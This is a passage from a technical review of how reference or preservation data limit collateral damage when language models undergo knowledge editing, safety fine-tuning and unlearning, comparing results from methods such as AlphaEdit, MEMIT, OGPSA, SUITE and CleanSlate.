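Kwon and colleagues proposed computing $C$ from text that the model generates. Their method, MOIR, picks one token at random from the model's vocabulary and lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, with no filtering. It repeats this 100,000 times, then runs the text through the model and averages the products of the keys. This takes about two hours per model, and the developer can reuse the result for every later edit.

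The random token makes the text more varied. When OLMo-2-7B-Instruct started from only the beginning-of-text marker, more than half of its samples opened with the marker for an assistant's turn, and many went on to solve a maths problem or refuse a request. With a random first token, no opening token accounted for more than 0.66% of samples, and the text included database queries, web pages, French and sports news. Averaged over four numbers of edits, the preservation score rose from 0.544 to 0.607. The gain came at larger numbers of edits, and the plain marker did slightly better after 1,000 edits (0.932 against 0.908). Seeds of two to four random tokens scored between the plain marker and the single random token on average, perhaps because random strings push the model towards text it would rarely generate.

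In the main experiments, Kwon and colleagues edited three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using deliberately false facts from the CounterFact benchmark. They applied the edits either all at once (batch editing) or one after another (sequential editing), then ran six general tests, including GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks). The table gives GSM8K accuracy after batch editing, in per cent.

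| Editor and number of edits | Model | Unedited | Wikipedia | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 20,000 | Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 10.9 | 79.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 20,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 71.8 | 71.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 20,000 | OLMo-2-7B | 77.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 78.7 | 84.7 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 4.0 | 37.5 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 | OLMo-2-7B | 77.3 | 35.1 | 48.3 |

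The first row, the paper's headline result, is an exception among the AlphaEdit results, because the source of the text made almost no difference on the other two models. The source did matter on all three models with MEMIT, but self-generated text only delayed the damage. After 5,000 MEMIT edits, Llama-3.1-8B scored about zero on GSM8K with either source.

Wikipedia reference data did not fully protect Qwen3-8B's knowledge either. After the 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the model's MMLU score fell from 73.0% to 53.5% with Wikipedia and to 67.7% with self-generated text.

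Some of the gain from self-generated text on Qwen3-8B may have come from weaker edits, since editing a model less also helps preserve it. After 10,000 batch edits, the model predicted 47.4% of the new answers' tokens correctly with self-generated text, compared with 62.0% with Wikipedia. But weaker edits can't explain the whole gap in preservation. Multiplying the success rate by the number of edits gives a rough count of the facts learned. With self-generated text, the model had learned about 4,700 facts after 10,000 edits and scored 75.9% on GSM8K. With Wikipedia, it had learned only about 4,000 facts after 5,000 edits, and its GSM8K score was 12.4%.

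Sequential editing gave a different trade-off. After 5,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B, self-generated text gave slightly higher edit success than Wikipedia text (85.3% against 81.4%) and far higher GSM8K accuracy (56.5% against 0.2%). However, the model got only 36.9% of neighbouring facts right, against 57.3% with Wikipedia text. Wikipedia text may well protect encyclopedic facts better than a mixture that includes a lot of code and dialogue.

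### Does broader text explain the gain?

Kwon and colleagues argue that Wikipedia is too narrow because it contains little code or worked mathematics, so a $C$ built from it does not protect the directions those skills need. They could test this on OLMo-2 because its developers had published its pretraining data. They built one $C$ from the full pretraining mix, in its original proportions, and another from a different sample of Wikipedia, taken from a curated collection called Dolma. All results below are percentages, measured after 2,000 MEMIT batch edits.

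| Source of $C$ | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Wikipedia sample | 14.0 | 35.2 | 52.7 |
| Dolma's Wikipedia sample | 23.2 | 37.8 | 55.0 |
| Full pretraining mix | 23.8 | 48.5 | 55.2 |

For code, a broader mix of text seems to have added almost nothing. The unedited model solved 64 HumanEval tasks. The edited model solved 23 with one Wikipedia sample, 38 with the Dolma sample of Wikipedia, and 39 with the full mix. Kwon and colleagues take the damage that remained with the Dolma sample as confirmation that the kind of text is at fault, not the particular copy of Wikipedia. That is hard to reconcile with the HumanEval scores, since the full mix left almost the same damage.

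The GSM8K results support Kwon and colleagues better. The second Wikipedia sample added 2.6 points, which could be chance, and the full mix added 13.3. But mathematical text made up only 0.6% of the mix and code 2.1%, while general web pages made up about 95%, so the web pages may account for most of the gain. Kwon and colleagues computed a separate matrix for each component before combining them, so testing the components one at a time would take little extra computation.

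The two Wikipedia samples may differ in their articles, their cleaning or the amount of text, and any of these could change $C$. Edit success fell from 83% to about 79% with both replacements, which may be a sign that the new matrices made the penalty stronger overall. If so, the edits would have been smaller, and code might have benefited whatever the text was about. An experiment that adjusted $\lambda$ until all three sources gave the same edit success would help to separate the effect of the penalty's strength from that of the text's content.

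Self-generated text did about as well as the full mix on this model, scoring 26.8% on HumanEval and 48.3% on GSM8K. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which changes what a model writes and which activations it uses, so that even the original pretraining data no longer matches them. To support this, they compared how well the model predicted different texts. By this measure, Wikipedia was roughly three to four times as far from the post-training data as the self-generated text was. But texts on different subjects can be equally predictable, so the comparison is weak evidence about coverage. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a heavily optimised model might generate too little text involving its rarer skills, which is an important weakness for a developer worried about unlisted behaviours. Some other methods also need no external reference data.

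### Reference text or the size of the update?

Yang and colleagues explain AlphaEdit's preservation differently. As the first section described, they found that its projector on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was almost the identity matrix under the default settings, and that switching it off hardly changed the results. Only a few dozen of more than 14,000 directions had eigenvalues above the threshold. If $P$ removes almost nothing, the choice of text used to compute it matters little.

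The size limit $\mu$ had a much larger effect. When Yang and colleagues set it to 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during editing, and performance collapsed. At 0.001 or above, the updates stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average editing score changed by less than two points on each of three models, so a developer mainly has to avoid setting the limit too low.

This appears to contradict the Qwen3-8B result. In AlphaEdit, $C$ acts only through the projector $P$, so changing the text can raise GSM8K from 10.9% to 79.9% only if it changes $P$ substantially. The two projectors on Qwen3-8B therefore can't both have been close to the identity.

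The studies are compatible, though, because they differ in several ways:

- Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits, while the gap on Qwen3-8B appeared in runs of several thousand.
- Their test with the projector switched off measured only whether edits succeeded, carried over to paraphrases and spared neighbouring facts. Maths and code could have suffered without affecting those scores.
- They used the default threshold for closing directions. Kwon and colleagues chose a threshold for each model from four values, some of them far lower, which would close more directions and give the reference text more influence.

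Changing the text made little difference on Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, which is consistent with a near-identity projector. MEMIT has no projector, so the finding about AlphaEdit doesn't apply to MEMIT's gains from self-generated text.

Another possible explanation for the Qwen3-8B result is that the self-generated text produced larger eigenvalues, so more directions exceeded the threshold and AlphaEdit closed more of them to edits. In that case, the model may have benefited from a stronger constraint rather than a better choice of directions. Yang and colleagues found that lowering the threshold, which also closes more directions, protected neighbouring facts but sharply reduced edit success. The lower edit success on Qwen3-8B in batch editing fits this explanation, but the higher success in sequential editing does not. Closing the same number of directions for both texts would show whether the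 explanation is correct.

Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, replaces the projector with a penalty on each weight's squared change, multiplied by an estimate of how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. These estimates are the diagonal entries of the Fisher curvature from the first section, and the method ignores the other entries. Computing them still requires reference data, and Yang and colleagues used 1,000 questions from MMLU.

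Yang and colleagues tested how much the reference data adds by giving every weight the same sensitivity, which leaves only a limit on the overall size of the update. Edit success and paraphrasing stayed about the same, while the score on neighbouring facts fell from 75.7% to 72.2%. The size limit therefore accounted for most of the method's performance, and the reference data added a few points. Even that gain is uncertain, because when they shuffled the order of the edits in three further runs, the full method averaged 73.9% on neighbouring facts, against 73.8% for AlphaEdit. Its clearest advantage in those runs was on paraphrases, with 92.7% against 90.2%.

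The number of MMLU questions had little effect on the average editing score, which stayed between 87.9% and 88.7% as the number rose from 50 to 2,000. These runs used only MMLU, so they don't show whether code or conversation would give different sensitivities. FisherEdit's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, did stay stable after 1,000 edits, even though MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions.

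CrispEdit, the constrained editor by Ikram and colleagues, lies between the two approaches. It combines the key covariance with a second matrix, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the layer's outputs, and confines edits to directions where the combined curvature is low. Yang and colleagues object that such a hard cut-off can also remove directions that the edit needs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *ManiEdit* that AlphaEdit leaves too little room for editing. That can be true only if the threshold is low enough to close many directions. *ManiEdit* instead returns to a penalty weighted by the key covariance for the model's original knowledge and keeps hard projection for earlier edits.

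### Leaks and long runs of edits

AlphaEdit's guarantee does not hold exactly even for the reference text. In theory, an update in the null space of $C$ leaves every output on that text unchanged. But Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $C$ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the only update in its exact null space is zero, which edits nothing. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues, such as those below 0.02, as zero, and as a result each edit slightly changes the outputs it is meant to preserve.

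These leaks can add up. If a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.01, an update of length 1 along it changes the outputs on the reference text by 0.01 in mean square. A hundred such updates in the same direction have a combined length of 100, so the mean-square change is 0.01 × 100², or 100. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over runs of 2,000 sequential edits on Llama-3-8B and often exceeded MEMIT's. This leakage damages listed behaviours, and a better choice of reference text would not prevent it.

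Accounting for earlier edits reduces the problem. *BetaEdit* proves that including the keys of past edits makes the total change to the weights smaller, as long as successive updates don't oppose each other. Including them therefore protects general abilities as well as the earlier edits, which fits Yang and colleagues' emphasis on size. The BetaEdit method keeps the projector but restores MEMIT's penalty on the reference text, so it also limits changes in the directions that AlphaEdit treats as empty.

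In an independent replication, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the original code and matched AlphaEdit's published editing scores after 2,000 edits. On Llama-3-8B, 99.3% of those edits succeeded, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% before editing to 69.0%. By 5,000 edits, the success rate was 49.0%, which is no better than chance because an edit counts as successful whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one.

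General abilities then declined too. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on yes-or-no reading questions had dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, measured on XSTest, also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. Edit success on GPT-J, an older model, fell to 48.3% at 5,000 edits but was back at 97.8% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether that recovery was real.

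AlphaEdit barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because their layers have a different structure. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even where their probability-based scores matched those in the original paper. Suresh and Hariharan fixed one suspected bug in the text generation, but the problem remained, and they don't know whether the editing or the code causes it.

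Kwon and colleagues got much better results on a closely related model. After 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits with ordinary Wikipedia text as the reference data, Llama-3.1-8B still scored 66.6% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% before editing. Suresh and Hariharan's Llama model nearly collapsed with the same kind of reference text, but they used the released settings and batches of 100, whereas Kwon and colleagues tuned the threshold and applied edits one at a time. Such settings can matter as much as the choice of text.

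### Projecting safety training away from reference gradients

In safety fine-tuning, the developer can apply the same idea to gradients instead of activations. Sun and colleagues do this in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* with a method called OGPSA. Every few training steps, it computes one average gradient for each reference dataset. It turns these into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes their components from the safety gradient $g$:

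$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g.$$

The model then takes a step along $-\tilde g$, which to first order leaves the loss on each reference dataset unchanged. SAVeR², from the previous section, removes a component only when it would do harm, but OGPSA always removes it, so it also loses any improvement that safety training might have brought on the reference data.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples. The reference data were 200 examples of helpful answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and 200 of truthful answers from HaluEval. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen model. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, SimpleQA measures recall of obscure facts, and IFEval measures instruction following. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

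| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 66.7 | 2.2 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| LoRA (training a few added weights) | 95.5 | 0.7 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| Mixing in 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| GPM, an earlier projection method | 86.7 | 1.1 | 73.0 | 61.9 |
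| OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain and nearly all of the general scores. Mixing in general data restored the SimpleQA score but lowered safety by 20 points, and instruction following still fell. OGPSA also took over an hour less than mixing did.

None of these scores would reveal the over-refusal described in the previous section. Sun and colleagues did use XSTest, but only its unsafe prompts, on which every refusal counts as a success.

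### What the reference examples need to contain

Sun and colleagues tested which reference data mattered by repeating the training with different reference directions. This time they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. HHH is a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| Reference directions | SimpleQA | IFEval | HHH | MMLU |
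|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 64.33 | 88.77 | 73.50 |
| None | 1.57 | 63.22 | 87.52 | 73.43 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.94 | 62.48 | 88.74 | 73.21 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.17 | 61.74 | 87.54 | 74.36 |
| Both, averaged into one | 3.28 | 61.00 | 89.21 | 73.07 |
| Both, kept separate | 3.35 | 63.40 | 90.68 | 72.79 |

Truthfulness data restored most of the lost SimpleQA accuracy, while helpfulness data restored little of it. Of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the model answered about 68 correctly without protection, 84 with helpfulness data and 137 with truthfulness data. Keeping the two directions separate gave the best overall balance.

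As the first section showed, an update can leave the average loss unchanged while making one of the behaviours worse. Using a separate direction for each behaviour prevents this to first order.

The experimental evidence for separate directions is weaker than this argument. It comes mostly from IFEval and HHH, where the gaps are only one or two points, and Sun and colleagues report no error bars. Their test of sample size suggests how much such scores can vary. With 50, 100, 150 and 200 examples per direction, the IFEval scores were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4, with no clear trend. SimpleQA scores stayed between 3.2 and 3.4, so 50 examples seem to have been enough to protect performance on it.

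Keeping the directions up to date mattered more than adding examples. When Sun and colleagues computed the directions only once, the SimpleQA score ended at 1.50, no better than without protection. Refreshing them every ten steps gave 2.91, and every five steps gave 3.35. The run lasted only about 78 steps, so the original gradients quickly became useless. In supervised fine-tuning, refreshing every 30 steps was enough to reach 3.61, compared with 1.02 for fixed directions. A developer who selects a preservation set using gradients measured before training may therefore rely on directions that soon become outdated.

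Neither reference dataset directly represented MMLU. Under DPO, the MMLU score was slightly lower with both directions (72.79) than without protection (73.43), so damage may have shifted from listed behaviours to unlisted ones. After supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, the Qwen model also scored lower with OGPSA (70.64) than without it (72.14). But OGPSA raised MMLU after supervised fine-tuning alone, and it raised the Llama model's score from 69.00 to 70.00 after the combined training. These differences are small and inconsistent, and may well be noise.

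Reference data may not have to match the skill it protects. Sun and colleagues replaced both reference datasets with 200 maths problems from GSM8K and repeated the supervised fine-tuning. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.79 without protection to 3.44, almost as high as with truthfulness data (3.70) and far above helpfulness data (1.16), even though school maths contains hardly any of the obscure facts that SimpleQA tests.

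One possible explanation is that safety training had mainly taught the model to decline questions whose answers it still knew. GSM8K and HaluEval both supply questions with definite answers, so protecting either might preserve the model's tendency to answer. Counting refusals and wrong answers on SimpleQA separately would test this. If the explanation is right, a developer who sorted the candidate pool by subject would have had no reason to choose maths problems to protect factual recall, even though they worked almost as well as the truthfulness data.

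## Which behaviours near the target are most at risk?

Sun and colleagues found that maths problems can protect recall of obscure facts, so a developer can't rely on subject alone to predict which behaviours an intervention will affect. Unlearning experiments test this more directly. Researchers remove some knowledge from a model, then compare the losses in several groups of questions, called neighbour sets, that resemble the forget set in different ways.

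Damage tends to be greater close to the target, at least when distance is measured in the model's internal representations. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that retained examples closer to the forget set by this measure degraded more after unlearning. A developer who writes prompts by hand needs a definition of "close" that doesn't depend on the model's internals.

Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, distinguish three kinds of neighbour. Suppose a model must forget that the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence. A direct neighbour is something linked to him, such as Florence itself. An indirect neighbour shares his field or period, as Petrarch does. A syntactic neighbour is a question of the same form, so "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?"

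### The same form of question

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared versions of all three. In their main experiment, the task was to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten famous people, represented by 150 questions. One neighbour set covered people in the same professions. Another covered people closely linked to the targets, which they defined as the person's and the target's Wikipedia pages linking to each other. GPT-4o wrote the questions from Wikipedia, and they kept only those the model could already answer.

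To find questions of the same form, they first had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder, leaving only the frame of each question. They then measured the Levenshtein distance between frames, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{length of the longer frame}}.$$

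Turning "When was X born?" into "Where was X born?" takes two character changes. The longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 0.88. Chang and Lee counted scores of 0.75 or more as the same form and scores of 0.4 or less as a different form. The measure compares spelling rather than grammar or meaning, so "In what year was X born?" scores only 0.58 against the first question, even though it asks the same thing.

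They then filled the frames from the forget set with people who appeared in none of the other groups. The other two neighbour sets contained only questions of a different form.

Some unlearning methods remove more than others, which would distort a comparison of side effects. Chang and Lee therefore adjusted each method's learning rate and number of passes through the data until its forgetting score, initially 0.30, was between 0.65 and 0.75. They scored answers to the retained questions from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures: word overlap with the right answer, the probability of that answer, similarity in meaning to the model's earlier output, and factual agreement. The table shows the percentage of that score lost when training included no preservation data.

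| Unlearning method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (raising the loss on the forget set) | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO (making the old answers less likely) | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| IDK (training on "I don't know") | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO (preferring "I don't know" to the old answer) | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Questions of the same form lost the most with every method, 3 to 9 points more than the next group. They also lost the most in all seven runs that Chang and Lee made with other training settings. But the losses were large in every group, and they depended more on the method than on the type of neighbour.

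The result is less certain on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Chang and Lee write that scores again fell more on questions of the same form, but their detailed results show the opposite for three of the four methods. With gradient ascent, for example, scores fell by 35% on these questions and by 42% on questions about other authors. With NPO, the two groups fell by about the same amount. Each group had only 34 questions.

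Another test used paraphrases of the retained questions. The group whose original questions shared the form of the forget set still lost more, by 2 to 9 points, which Chang and Lee take as a sign that the effect goes beyond surface wording. However, the two groups finished with almost the same scores (0.310 and 0.313 after gradient ascent, for example), and the same-form group lost more because it had started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617.

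Stronger evidence against relying on subject comes from Chang and Lee, who also filled the frames with companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. Although the model had to forget only people, gradient ascent reduced scores on these questions by 79% to 84%, compared with 51% on questions about other people. NPO's scores on the four non-human groups are identical to gradient ascent's to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error, but IDK shows the same pattern.

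*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how forgotten knowledge comes back, and it separates the form of a question from its subject more cleanly. A model that has unlearned some authors' names is trained further on either other facts about the same authors or questions asking for different authors' names. The paper's subtitle calls syntax "the hidden driver of unlearning failures".

### Using neighbours as preservation data

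Chang and Lee next used each neighbour set as the preservation set and tested the model on all three sets. The table shows the scores averaged over the four unlearning methods.

| Preservation data | Penalty | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| None | | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Same profession | Prediction loss | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
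| Linked people | Prediction loss | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Same form | Prediction loss | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Same profession | KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Linked people | KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Same form | KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Questions of the same form protected their own group best and protected the other groups about as well as the alternatives did, or better. The one clear exception was with prediction loss, where questions about linked people protected their own group slightly better than questions of the same form did. Questions about the same profession protected that profession less well than questions of the same form did.

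Even the best preservation data left most of the damage, and some sets barely reduced it. Chang and Lee studied only the removal of knowledge about people or fictional authors, in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for other targets.

Bushipaka and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of neighbour. They also point out that definitions like Chang and Lee's, which require links in both directions, miss some neighbours. Varchi's Wikipedia page links to Florence, but Florence's page does not link back, so these definitions would leave Florence out.

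A varied preservation set helps only if the training uses it. Many unlearning experiments draw one retained example for each forgotten one. Bushipaka and colleagues used 98 forget examples and four passes, so a model trained this way would see at most 392 of their 1,801 retained examples. They found that this kind of sampling worked poorly and propose pairing each person in the forget set with that person's neighbours.

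### Other facts about the same subject

Chang and Lee wanted the model to forget everything about each target person, so none of their retained questions were about that person. Peleg and colleagues include retained questions about the target subject in SUITE, a dataset for training and testing. Its four targets are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each target consists of 25 facts, and SUITE uses several kinds of question to check what the model should keep.

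| Kind of question | Example when the target is the Challenger disaster |
|---|---|
| Tier 0, the same subject | The year of the shuttle Challenger's first flight |
| Tiers 1 to 15, increasingly distant | The Columbia disaster, then other accidents and space missions |
| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished a race |
| Shared words | The depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific |
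| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

Gemini 3 Pro proposed the tiers, and Peleg and colleagues checked them by hand. The training data contain half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10, half of those with the same form or shared words, and a third of the general ones. The rest are for testing. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, which shows whether protection extends to topics further away than any in the preservation set.

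Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a narrower set, modelled on an earlier benchmark. Its retained questions came only from related topics. None were about the shuttle itself, and none were chosen for their form or words. The table shows percentage accuracy on the SUITE test.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form | Shared words | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
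| Before unlearning | 44 | 36 | 48 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 21 | 38 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 34 | 20 | 64 | 87 |
| RMU | 0 | 38 | 45 | 34 | 56 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0 | 36 | 43 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 32 | 43 | 36 | 70 | 87 |

Other facts about the same subject were by far the most vulnerable, and four of the six methods erased them. For some methods, questions of the same form as the target were the next most vulnerable. But JensUn++, developed by Peleg and colleagues, did no measurable harm to questions that shared the target's form or words, so forgetting does not inevitably damage them.

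Shared words can trigger damage, and the effect can depend on capitalisation. After unlearning with RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget data, the model failed whenever the input contained "Challenger" but not when it contained "challenger".

The narrow set's own evaluation didn't reveal any of this because it reused the retained questions from training. With GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained answers, accuracy on those questions rose from 27.7% to 44.9%. On new questions from the same five tiers, it fell from 36.0% to 13.6%. The model had memorised the preservation set while losing much of the knowledge the set represented. Methods that trained the model to match its old outputs generally did less harm than those that trained it on the correct answers.

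### Better training data helped most methods

Peleg and colleagues then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's own training data. Retention is average accuracy on all the retained test questions. A target fact counts as still known if the model gives the answer to any version of a question about it. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Retention, narrow data | Retention, SUITE data | Target facts still known, narrow data | Target facts still known, SUITE data |
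|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

With GradDiff, the better data recovered more than three quarters of the lost retention and increased forgetting of the target. Retention under NPO did not improve, so the benefit depends on the method. But the NPO comparison involves unequal amounts of forgetting. NPO left almost every target fact recoverable with the narrow data and removed most of them with SUITE, with about the same loss of retention. RMU kept more knowledge but still failed to forget the target.

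The preservation data is only one source of the gains. SUITE also adds questions that give the fact and ask for the event, and paraphrases of all the forget questions. An experiment that changed only the retained questions would show how much they contribute.

Later experiments removed all four topics one after another. Tier 0 again lost the most accuracy with nearly every method, even though the training data now covered it. On the same Llama model, Tier 0 accuracy fell from 44.0% to 17.3% with GradDiff, but by only about five points with JensUn++.

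Beyond tier 0, more distant topics sometimes lost as much accuracy as nearer ones, or more. GradDiff lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 5 points in tiers 1 to 10 and by 10 points in tiers 11 to 15. On a Ministral model of similar size, the losses were 14 and 20 points. The more distant topics may have lost more because the training data left them out. The other methods gave mixed results, and in several cases the losses were similar in both ranges. A developer who fills a preservation set with close neighbours can't assume that everything further away is safe.

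Scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, showed almost none of this. After each method removed the four topics, the Llama model scored within one point of its original 58.0%. *RA$^2$* (2026), which presents an unlearning method that uses retained examples as anchors, reports a similar pattern. Cutting the number of anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered one measure of knowledge close to the target from 41.8% to 37.0% but left MMLU nearly unchanged. With a single anchor, the model scored 42.1% on the same measure, so having fewer anchors can't by itself explain the drop.

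### The forget data also determine the damage

Developers can reduce damage by more carefully choosing which examples the model should forget. In *UPCORE*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) had a model unlearn one topic at a time and examined which properties of the forget set predicted greater damage. The best predictor was how widely the forget questions were spread in the model's internal representations. Damage did not correlate strongly with the model's confidence or with gradient similarity.

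UPCORE selects the forget data, not the preservation set, which the training uses separately. It uses an algorithm called an isolation forest to find outliers among the model's representations of the forget questions. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features, and a point that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier. UPCORE removes the most isolated 10% of the forget examples and unlearns the rest.

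The model usually forgets the examples removed from the forget set too, because unlearning spreads to similar questions. Patil and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, refusal training and NPO. With all three, it gave a better balance between forgetting and preserved ability than using the whole forget set. It also did better than removing examples at random, so the gain doesn't come simply from having less to forget.

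For some unlearning requests, nobody knows which data to forget. A songwriter might ask a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song, but the lyrics may be scattered across the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports finding lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file and a restaurant review. The paper's CleanSlate benchmark tests the whole process of turning such a request into a set of data to forget and then unlearning it.

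CleanSlate covers 4,616 songs and 50 books, and each request names 50 works. A passage counts as reproducible if the model, given 100 characters of the text, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100 characters. Jha and colleagues built forget sets by searching training data for keywords or exact matches. As a stress test, they also used the same passages they would test the model on. The table shows averages over six models with SimNPO, a variant of NPO.

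| Source of forget data | Target passages suppressed (%) | Other works' passages suppressed (%) | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining data | 21.4 | 23.4 | −0.5 |
| Keyword search, later training data | 20.5 | 26.1 | −1.0 |
| Exact-match search, later training data | 21.6 | 26.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4 | 86.3 | −5.5 |

None of these forget sets removed only the requested works. Using the exact passages almost eliminated the target text but also removed most of the other works' text. Some developers might welcome that second effect, since they may not want a model to recite any lyrics. The loss of general ability is harder to excuse. Llama-3.1-8B lost 37.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while OLMo-3-7B lost 0.1.

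The forget sets also differed in size, and a larger set means more training steps. Some of the extra damage may come from the additional training rather than from the content of the passages.

The unlearning method also affected the results. On three of the models, unlearning with the exact passages lowered general ability by 5.1 points under SimNPO but raised it by 0.1 under UNDIAL. Both methods removed all the target text and about 84% of the rest. With one of the keyword-search sets, SimNPO suppressed 10.5% of the target passages, while UNDIAL suppressed 98.2%. Jha and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the forget data and the method together.

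### Losses that follow from the request

If a model learned a skill partly from the data it must forget, the request may require it to lose some of that skill, so some of these losses may not be damage.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose judging such cases against a model retrained from scratch without the forget data. Suppose a developer trained a model on mathematical solutions copied from a competitor without permission and must now remove their influence. The unlearned model should be worse at mathematics in general if the retrained model is, but unlearning should not suppress any skill the retrained model still has.

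This standard divides any loss into two parts. Let $s$ be the score on some retained behaviour. Then

$$s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}} = (s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{retrained}}) + (s_{\text{retrained}} - s_{\text{new}}).$$

The first bracket is the entailed loss, and the second, if positive, is avoidable damage. If the original model scores 80%, the retrained one 72% and the unlearned one 60%, 8 points of the loss are entailed and 12 are avoidable. If the unlearned model scores 78% instead, the forget data probably still influences it. "Avoidable" means only that a model trained without the forget data could have the skill, and existing unlearning methods may not be able to produce such a model.

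Entailed loss probably doesn't explain most of the damage to answers to questions of the same form. Removing ten celebrities from the training data would hardly stop a model from answering similar questions about other people or companies. Entailed loss is a more plausible explanation for the damage in SUITE's tier 0, because texts about the Challenger disaster often also describe the shuttle's earlier flights.

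A different kind of conflict arises when the forget and retain gradients are too similar. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, consider one small training step of limited length, which must raise the forget loss by some minimum amount. Let $q$ be that amount as a fraction of the largest increase that a step of this length could achieve. To first order, they prove that every such step raises the average retain loss if and only if

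$$\cos\varphi > \sqrt{1 - q^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two average gradients. If the developer demands 60% of the largest possible increase, the conflict is unavoidable once the cosine exceeds 0.8. If the developer demands only 10%, the threshold rises to 0.995, so smaller demands leave more room to protect the retained data. But Chen and colleagues also found that the conflict tends to grow as unlearning proceeds.

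Their condition applies only to a single step from the model's current parameters. It does not show that fulfilling the request requires losing the skill, because a retrained model might still have it. In one of their experiments, the retained data included paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten. The gradients conflicted more than without the paraphrases, but Chen and colleagues' method still raised the forget loss while lowering the retain loss. A model retrained on those paraphrases would still know the facts, so by Yoon and colleagues' standard, the unlearned model should too.

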